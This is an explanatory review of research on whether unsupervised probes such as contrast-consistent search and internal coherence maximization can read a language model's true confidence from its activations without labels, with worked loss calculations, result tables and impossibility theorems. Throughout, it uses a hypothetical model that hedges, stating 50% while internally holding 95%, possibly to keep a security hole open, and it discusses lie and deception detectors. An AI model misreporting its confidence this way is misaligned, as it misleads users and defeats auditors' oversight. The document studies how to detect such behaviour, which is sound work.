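# Whether unsupervised probes can reveal a language model's true confidence without labels

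## The problem: deciding whether a model is really unsure

Language models can generate a figure for how confident they are in an answer, and people use it to decide how far to rely on that answer. Like any other text a model generates, the figure can be wrong or slanted. One way to check it is to apply a small classifier, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes internally. A probe normally learns from questions with known answers, but for some questions nobody has reliable answers, so the probe has to learn without them.

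Suppose a user shows two models the same program and asks whether it contains a security hole. Both reply, "I'm about 50% sure it does." The first, the unsure model, has no better information and internally favours neither answer. The second, the hedging model, internally assigns "yes" a probability of 95%. Its training may have rewarded modest-sounding answers, or it may have something to gain if the hole stays open. The identical replies don't show the user which model is unsure, and asking again will probably produce the same hedge.

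Stated and internal confidence do differ in real models, though often because the model overstates its confidence rather than understating it by hedging. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities the models gave to their answer tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

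### Activations, probes and two ways to score them

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a linear probe, which is about the simplest instrument that can read them. If φ(x) stands for the activations on a statement x, the probe computes

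p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where θ holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe means choosing θ and b; the language model itself does not change. Geometrically, θ picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

Training with labels starts from statements that somebody has marked true or false, and adjusts θ and b until the probe gives high numbers to the true ones and low numbers to the false ones. Training without labels uses the same statements without the marks, so it needs another target. Burns and colleagues took theirs from logic. A clear-cut question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer, so their probabilities should sum to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that meets this condition.

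Researchers score measures of confidence in two ways that are easy to confuse. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case, such as a correct answer, above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely probabilities match frequencies, so if a measure is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. A probe that gave 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one would have a perfect AUROC but be useless as a gauge of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a milder mismatch between the two measures in GPT-4o. They had to divide the model's raw answer scores by 4.1 to bring its probabilities into line with its accuracy. The AUROC was 0.90 both before and after the correction, because rescaling doesn't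 change the order of the answers.

### What "true confidence" can mean

A user deciding whether to run the program wants to know the chance that the answer is correct, meaning the share of similar answers that turn out right. That share depends on both the model and the world. Calibration, as just defined, is how closely a number matches this share.

An auditor who suspects a model is hedging wants to know its credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the term. On the mentalist reading, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with preferences, causes behaviour. On the behaviourist reading, it is a number derived from an agent's choices. Both tie credence to action. If the hedging model had to decide whether to run the program on its own machine,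 its choice would presumably reflect the 95%. Philosophers usually also require credences to be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability across related questions. A model with a 95% credence that the hole exists should have a 5% credence that it does not.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's output probabilities concern the next token, and that inferring credences (strengths of belief) from them requires an account of how the two are related. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

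Some of the better evidence since then comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues. They gave the model Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They computed the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted it while the model worked through 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Changes in the model's confidence in its options accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and a change in how it turned confidence into a decision accounted for about a quarter. So something in the activations functions as a credence, at least when the model decides whether to abstain. However, the researchers defined "high confidence" as a large margin between the best answer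 and the abstain option, so the difference they computed partly reflected the same decision they then used it to shift.

The remaining candidate is what the model would report if it were honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. This definition separates accuracy (whether the model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs). An honest report can still misstate the credence behind the model's behaviour, because accurate reporting requires self-knowledge as well as sincerity.

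*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) partly measures how far these quantities diverge in practice. Models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told what would follow. Later they chose whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Kumaran then trained two labelled probes on Gemma 4 31B, both reading activations from just after the answer. The probe trained on correctness reached an AUROC of about 0.66, and the probe trained on the later decision reached about 0.94. The components the two probes picked out were nearly orthogonal. The same activations can therefore yield quite different "confidence probes", depending on the label used in training.

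### A mistake held with confidence

These meanings are easiest to tell apart when a model is sure of something false. There has never been a seahorse emoji, but heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that GPT-5 kept trying to produce one. Many people on social media are certain they remember it.

Suppose the hedging model has 95% credence that the emoji exists but tells the user 50%. The emoji does not exist, so the chance that "yes" is correct is zero. The honest report is still 95%, provided the model can accurately identify its own credence. A probe that returned 2% would be right about Unicode but would not help the auditor. Compared with the stated 50%, it would even suggest that the model had overstated its confidence, when it had understated it.

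Training on truth labels pushes a probe toward that 2%. A model's activations might contain one direction that tracks its credence and another that tracks truth somewhat better, for instance because it also registers that a claim is a popular error. Both directions classify "cats are mammals" as true, so the label on that example can't favour either one. They differ only on the misconceptions, which the credence direction classifies as true and the labels mark as false. Training treats this mismatch as an error to reduce, so the only examples that separate belief from truth push the probe toward truth.

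Probes trained on true/false labels can track what a model believes rather than what is true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models and then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge. The probes classed many of the implanted falsehoods as true, as a probe that tracks belief should. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a similar pattern in models' own wrong answers. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but contradict this when asked directly where she was born. Probes trained on true and false answers from other datasets were poor at spotting such errors, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer. Yang and Jia also used the same labelled data to compute a direction for steering the model's activations. Models retracted more than 70% of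 the time when steered toward disbelief and almost never when steered toward belief.

Presumably this happens because most training questions are easy and the model agrees with their labels, so a credence direction fits them well enough. The training set happens to be made up this way, and adding more misconceptions to it could change the result. Yang and Jia's result also complicates the idea of a single true credence, because the belief that governed retraction was momentary and conflicted with the answers the same model gave when asked separately.

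### Why do without labels

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) remark in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is not yet a well-defined procedure for the obvious remedy, labelling each statement with what the model believes. They make the point in passing, in a paper that mainly criticizes label-free methods, and add that a model's knowledge may differ both from what people know and from what people think the model knows. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) go further in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggesting that for current models there may, in the worst case, be no determinate answer to what they believe. One of their reasons is that a prompt meant to make a model lie can instead appear to change its belief, so that the model is no longer lying when it gives the false answer.

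Researchers do have working substitutes, most of which involve asking the model under neutral conditions. Ren and colleagues ask a neutral question three times, add indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and record "no belief" where the replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge. This works tolerably for outright lies but does little to distinguish the two models in the opening example, which give the same noncommittal reply every time and would presumably get the same mark. The benchmark also does not count evasion as lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question from the default assistant and discards every question on which the assistant disagrees with the facts, which would exclude the seahorse example. On the remaining questions, truth and default belief coincide, so a high score cannot show which of them a probe detects. Cooney, Africa and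 Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this approach is circular, because establishing what a model believes behind its statements is already a form of lie detection.

Ordinary truth labels also become unreliable or unavailable when questions are hard. Burns and colleagues first argued against relying on people for them, because a model trained to imitate human text may pick up human misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce falsehoods the raters cannot detect. A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness. If nobody can tell whether a program has a security hole, the label will be missing or a guess.

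People's labeling mistakes follow patterns, so they don't tend to cancel out over many examples as random mistakes would. Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may believe the emoji exists because so many people in the training data do. An annotator with the same false memory would mark the claim true. Predicting what people write requires some information about what they think, so a model's activations very likely encode whether a person would say yes. That feature matches the annotator's wrong labels as well as the right ones, while the truth matches only the right ones. Given enough such labels, training will favor a probe that reads popular opinion.

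A middle course is to train the probe on easy questions, where the labels are reliable, and hope that it carries over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, treat this as the main rival to label-free training. But it still relies on truth labels, and when several features agree on the easy questions, those questions provide no basis for choosing which feature the probe should follow on the hard ones.

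Label-free training looks attractive against this background, perhaps more for detecting hedges than for finding facts. An objective that rewards only coherence does not penalize misconceptions. A model that assigns 95% to the seahorse emoji existing and 5% to it not existing is coherent, and no label marks the 95% as an error. However, a label-free method may still pick up popular opinion instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient in a model than truth, meaning that they account for more of the variation in its activations.

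To tell the unsure model from the hedging model, a probe therefore has to find the right feature, which here is the credence behind the model's behaviour. Its output also has to mean confidence. A probe that only sorts "yes" from "no" might output "yes" for both models, but the auditor needs to see 0.5 for the unsure one and 0.95 for the hedging one. Finally, somebody must be able to check both of these things without the labels the probe was meant to replace. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no such check exists, for instance when the task is to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, a method's inadequacy may stay hidden until it fails catastrophically.

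## How contrast-consistent search works and what it scored

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels because it trains a probe on pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, and training doesn't require knowing which one. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth takes opposite values on the two statements and that few other features in a model's activations are likely to, so a probe that consistently gives the two statements opposite scores has a good chance of having found truth. Most later work on label-free probes builds on CCS or compares new methods with it.

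### From a question to a prediction

The first step is to turn each question into a contrast pair by attaching each of its two possible answers. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which adapts CCS to ranking tasks, gives the pair "Are elephants mammals? Yes" and "Are elephants mammals? No". Any two answers that exclude each other will work, so for film reviews Burns and colleagues attached "positive" and "negative". The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of each. The text ending in "Yes" is called x⁺ and the text ending in "No" is called x⁻.

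The activations on these two texts differ because the texts end in different words and because one is true and the other is false. The difference in wording is a problem because a probe that detected only the final word could give 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. Every pair would then get confident, opposite scores, regardless of the facts about elephants.

To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same, separately, for the "No" texts:

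φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. Suppose that along some direction, "Yes" adds 5 and "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. A question whose right answer is "Yes" then gives a pair at 6 and −6, and a question whose right answer is "No" gives a pair at 4 and −4. If both kinds of question are equally common, the averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves +1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and +1 for the second, so only the effect of truth remains.

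The probe is the one described earlier, now applied to the adjusted activations:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the sum of two penalties, or losses. The consistency loss measures how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 1:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

By itself this has a useless solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly. Burns and colleagues therefore add a confidence loss:

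L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The confidence loss is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A useless probe that outputs 0 for everything would also minimize this loss, but the consistency loss rules that out.

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to the "Yes" text about elephants and 0.3 to the "No" text. An output of 0.3 for "No" implies 0.7 for "Yes", which is 0.1 away from 0.8, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the two outputs is 0.3, so the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.10, and training would reduce it mainly by lowering the 0.3.

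| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The loss penalizes 0.5 even on questions where the model is unsure. It is also the same for 0.95 and 0.05 as for 0.05 and 0.95, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues published scores based on whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions.

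Training starts from a random direction, and different starts can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question with the finished probe, they average its two estimates of "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

For the elephants this is ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75. Anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes". The scores below depend only on whether the number is above 0.5, so they do not measure calibration.

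### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all long superseded, and ten datasets. The questions covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, whether one sentence implies another, and which ending suits a short story, among other subjects. They drew 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and trained CCS on 60% of them. They phrased each question in about nine ways.

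Burns and colleagues compared the probe with two other sources of answers. The first was the model's zero-shot answer, meaning its choice between the two answers without seeing any worked examples. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so they moved the threshold until the predictions split evenly. This calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The second was a probe trained with true labels on the same activations, which they treated as the ceiling for CCS.

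| Model | Calibrated zero-shot answers (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were right 90.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

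CCS's four-point advantage was notable for a method that used neither labels nor the model's answers, but it was uneven. T5 alone accounts for more than half of it, and the average gain across the other four models is just under two points. CCS also scored 12.5 points below the labelled probe, so the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find. But its accuracy varied less across differently worded prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

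A probe could reach such scores by exploiting a quirk of one dataset, for instance if one of its two labels tended to be correct. Burns and colleagues checked this by training probes on one dataset and testing them on another. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% in these transfer tests, slightly more than probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. The direction CCS found was therefore useful for several kinds of question. However, the researchers normalized the activations separately for each dataset, so each transfer test still used a batch of unlabelled questions from the new task.

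### The misleading-prompt test

In the experiment closest to the problem of a hedging model, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models answer wrongly. They placed a series of absurd questions and answers before each real question, including claims that Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models tend to continue text in the style in which it began, so the researchers hoped the models would give more wrong answers even where they internally represented the correct ones.

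This appeared to work with UnifiedQA. The accuracy of the model's calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The labelled probe stayed at about 90%, so the prefix had not removed the information from the activations.

This result suggested that a user could consult the probe when there was reason to distrust the model's answer. When the probe and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and their accuracies set a minimum on how often it must be the probe. The worst case for the probe is that the two are never wrong about the same question. With the prefix, the probe alone would then be wrong on 16.2% of questions and the model alone on 29.1%, so the probe would be right in at least 64% of their disagreements. Without the prefix, the same calculation guarantees only 52%, barely better than chance. The probe therefore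 seemed most useful when the model's answers had become unreliable. Burns and colleagues imagined AI agents trained to play Diplomacy, a game in which players gain by lying to one another, and suggested that a method like CCS might find internal representations of truth that contradict the agents' statements.

The evidence for this was weaker than the headline figures suggest. The prefix had little effect on most of the models, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2%. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because of the unusual format, not because it was imitating falsehoods. After the misleading prefix, words irrelevant to the question became more probable than the real answers. Many of these words were numbers, like several answers in the prefix, which Burns and colleagues took as some evidence of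 imitation. But the model may have failed to follow the task, which is different from representing an answer internally and not outputting it.

The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the answer. The steady 82.1% and 83.8% came from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. A probe close to the model's output can evidently become less accurate when the output does. Burns and colleagues suggest that layers further from the output are more robust, which is plausible, but an auditor would still need to know in advance which layer to trust.

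Another experiment better supports the claim that CCS recovers more than the model's output contains. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. Each input was an Amazon review with no words missing and the label "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, so the model's outputs at the final token should have had little to do with the label. Answers extracted from those outputs were right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7% of the time. So a probe can find answers that the outputs reveal less reliably, at least when the answer is the sentiment of a review.

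None of these experiments involved a model that expressed a degree of confidence, and Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie. They also say that CCS works only if the model can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it.

### How much the contrast pairs do

Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that uses neither loss. For each pair, it subtracts the adjusted activations on the "No" text from those on the "Yes" text, which cancels out everything the two texts share, such as topic and style. In the made-up example above, the difference is +2 for a question whose answer is "Yes" and −2 for one whose answer is "No". The method then finds the direction along which the differences vary most, called the top principal component, and sorts the questions by whether their differences fall above or below zero along it.

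This variant averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2%.

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that these gaps are small. Using slightly lower figures than the CCS paper now gives, he calculated that the two alternatives reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Guessing scores 50% on balanced questions, but even counting only accuracy above that level, the principal-component variant achieves about 95% of what CCS does. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and that, once researchers have them, standard statistical tools find the direction about as well as the new losses. He added that even the remaining gap might exist because CCS can adjust its threshold through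 the constant b, whereas the alternatives always use zero.

He also gives a mathematical reason for the similarity, which he credits to Nora Belrose. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalization has already made the average of each zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles the confidence loss. The last term is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency loss. A pair at 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a pair at 1 and 1 contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Looking for the direction of greatest variance is therefore already a search for confident, opposite scores.

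Emmons compares this with 2016 work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. Those researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the differences between their vectors, and found that the top principal component tracked gender. Nothing in the procedure specifies gender, so the choice of pairs determined what it found, and presumably the same applies when the procedure is used to find truth.

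Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on Llama-2-7b with nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, they then trained with one loss at a time. The confidence loss alone gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%. Although the consistency loss is the part that expresses the logic of truth and falsehood, it gave only 60% to 70% alone, and 58% to 77% when they altered the training to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

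Schouten and Bloem argue that a direction along which the activations hardly vary will give every text a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities for each pair sum to nearly 1 whatever the texts say. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions and toward those with high variance, which in contrast pairs often include truth. They propose measuring consistency relative to the size of the scores instead. This turns the search into a standard matrix calculation that needs no random starts, and it matched CCS wherever CCS gave stable results.

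The top principal component was less reliable than Emmons's figures imply. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer itself, it did about as well as CCS on most datasets. When they read them one token later, at the full stop, its score fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92% to 98%. In all three cases the second or fourth component was still a good direction, but the variant offers no way to tell which component to use without labels. So contrast pairs make truth easy to find when it is the largest remaining difference between the two texts, and the choice of objective matters more when it is not.

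COPA, one of the nine datasets, asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on it at the answer token, and its accuracy varied between random starts. Schouten and Bloem examined the most consistent direction their own method found and concluded that it tracked whether an option was pleasant rather than whether it was correct. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, it separated the option in which the guests went hungry from the one in which they were gracious. Their second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The emotional contrast was already in the dataset, because the two options in a COPA question often differ in tone as well as in plausibility.

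### A newer method and a newer comparison

By 2025, researchers had a label-free method with much higher scores. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses a model's predictions where CCS uses its activations. ICM assigns "true" or "false" to every example in a dataset and looks for the assignment that fits together best. The fit has two parts:

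U = α·P − I

P measures mutual predictability by adding up the log probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true". α sets the balance between P and I.

Suppose the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" is already labeled true. The model will then assign a high probability to the claim "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests," because both labels fit one concept of harmlessness. Labels that follow no common concept are hard to predict from one another, so they score badly on mutual predictability. Checking every possible assignment would take too long, so ICM starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and keeps most changes that improve the score or reduce it only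 slightly. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the finished labels so that it gives such answers directly.

The comparison of ICM with CCS used three benchmarks and Llama 3.1 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the task is to decide whether a proposed solution is correct. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. In Alpaca, the task is to decide which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless.

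| Benchmark | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Fine-tuning on the dataset's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The CCS scores are inflated because Wen and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two possible readings of the probe's output. CCS still barely beat chance on Alpaca, and on TruthfulQA it scored only about three points above the roughly 60% the model achieved when asked directly. That is too inaccurate for an auditor to overrule a model's statement based on the probe.

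A low score on TruthfulQA could also mean that the model shares some of the misconceptions being tested, as with the seahorse emoji. Even a probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would be marked wrong on those questions. This is unlikely to explain the low scores on GSM8K or Alpaca, where popular misconceptions play no obvious part.

ICM's advantage is also less clear than it looks in the table. CCS trains a linear probe and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas ICM ends by retraining the model, so the figures compare whole procedures, not just ways of doing without labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a probe based on mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS on a few datasets. This suggests that much of ICM's lead comes from working with the model's predictions and retraining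 it.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result as well. ICM's rule against contradictions used the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to receive the same label if they were in fact both true or both false. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that is not its country's seat of government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome and Moscow, which are all wrong. A model that recognized only one of them as wrong would have to mark the others wrong too. This probably inflated the 90.9%, although Wen and colleagues report that dropping the rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

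Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code with settings that the original team confirmed, but could not reproduce its results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program finished a batch of 256 examples. A user without true labels would not have known when to stop the program.

A procedure that needs much less computation worked better. It asks the model for labels, removes contradictions, shows the model some of the resulting labels as worked examples, and repeats. This closed 83% to 100% of the performance gap between the model answering unaided and answering after seeing many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, presumably because they made the task and its format clear. Since random labels can close so much of the gap, high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a method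 can extract knowledge nobody can check.

Canavan and colleagues make the same criticism of the datasets researchers usually use to test CCS, ICM and related methods. In most of these datasets, no other feature is more salient than truth, the two answers are equally common, and the model can answer every question. Those conditions favor any method that relies on the most prominent difference between examples. They also leave out cases where the model is unsure, since it has little to be unsure about on such questions.

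Another weakness of ICM for the problem of hedging is that it relies on the model's own output probabilities, which an auditor has reason to doubt when the model may be slanting its answers. A probe on the activations might be independent of them. ICM also uses only the labels "true" and "false", with no label for a question on which the model is undecided.

Like CCS, ICM depends on which concept is most prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. They counted the sun poem as the better one in every pair, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with the model's concept of a good poem.

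## Proofs that consistency does not single out truth

CCS relies on the assumption that few features other than truth take opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for every yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, some probe with the lowest possible loss classifies the questions by exactly that feature. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth.

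### The two theorems

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 when the right answer is "Yes", or 1 when the question has an even number of words. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that gives h(q) to the "Yes" text of a question q and the opposite value to the "No" text:

p(x⁺) = h(q)

p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, and the answer it reports for each question is h(q). The proof only requires putting these values into the formulas for the two losses and the averaged prediction:

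L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

p̃ = ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

The second line is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. Here is the word-count feature applied to four questions:

| Question | Words | Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | CCS loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
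|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are elephants mammals? | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is the sun cold? | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Can pigs fly? | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The probe is right half the time, by luck, but its loss is zero, the same as for a probe that gave all the right answers. Four questions have 16 possible patterns of "Yes" and "No", each with its own zero-loss probe. For 1,000 questions there are about 10³⁰¹ patterns, and only one of them is the set of right answers.

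An auditor looking for credences is even worse off, because the loss penalizes outputs of 0.5. The word-count probe therefore gets a better loss than a probe that outputs an unsure model's exact credences.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. Theorem 2 covers probes with intermediate outputs. Start with any probe p and choose any yes/no feature g as the target. Where p's answer to a question already matches g, leave its two outputs alone. Where it differs, replace each output with 1 minus that output. The new probe has the same loss as the old one and reports g on every question (leaving aside averages of exactly 0.5). In symbols, if f(q) is the answer that p gives to question q, the new probe is

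p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)]

where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a, which equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1.

The proof needs a small change to the loss. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which biases probes downward. If a probe had to give every text the same output, its best choice would be 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this bias, so they made the loss symmetric:

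L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The earlier probe gave 0.8 to the "Yes" text about elephants and 0.3 to the "No" text. Flipping both outputs gives 0.2 and 0.7. The outputs sum to 1.1 before the flip and 0.9 after it, which are equally far from 1, so the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The symmetric confidence loss is computed from the same four numbers in both cases (0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8), so it stays at 0.04. But the probe's estimate that elephants are mammals drops from 0.75 to 0.25. Under the original loss, the flip would have reduced the total from 0.10 to 0.05, so the wrong answer would have scored better.

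### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about which probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express a given rival, and that training may not find the rival even if a linear probe can express it.

Requiring the probe to be linear does exclude many probes. The word-count probe cannot just detect even word counts, because both halves of a pair contain the same question. It has to give 1 to the "Yes" texts of questions with an even word count and the "No" texts of questions with an odd one. If one side of a square represents whether the count is even or odd and the other represents the final word, the texts that should get 1 sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the rest. A linear probe can pick them out only if the model itself computes this combination, known as an exclusive or (XOR), and represents it along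 an additional direction.

But truth has the same structure. A text is true if it ends in "Yes" and the correct answer is yes, or ends in "No" and the correct answer is no. Linearity therefore helps CCS only if models compute this combination for truth and for few other features. That sounds plausible, since whether an answer is correct is obviously more useful to a model than whether it matches a word count.

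*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments that were meant to refute the idea that models compute XORs of unrelated features but ended up supporting it. The model LLaMA-2-13B processed statements about the locations of cities. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes trained with labels could identify the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, although the model had no apparent use for it. Subtracting separate averages for statements with and without "not", much as CCS does for "Yes" and "No", removed the linear signal for "not" but left the signal for the XOR.

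These rival directions were weak. The two basic features appeared along the third and first principal components, but their XOR was visible only from the sixth onward. One commenter tried a different model on Amazon reviews and got at most 75% accuracy on the XOR, compared with over 90% on each feature alone. All these probes used labels, so the results show that a linear rival can exist but don't show that CCS would find it.

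A linear probe can also match an arbitrary pattern on its training questions because it has so many weights. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, while 600 contrast pairs contain only 1,200 texts, so the probe can normally fit almost any set of answers. This kind of rival is less worrying because its loss would rise on new questions, which a researcher could notice without labels, whereas a feature the model really represents would pass the same check.

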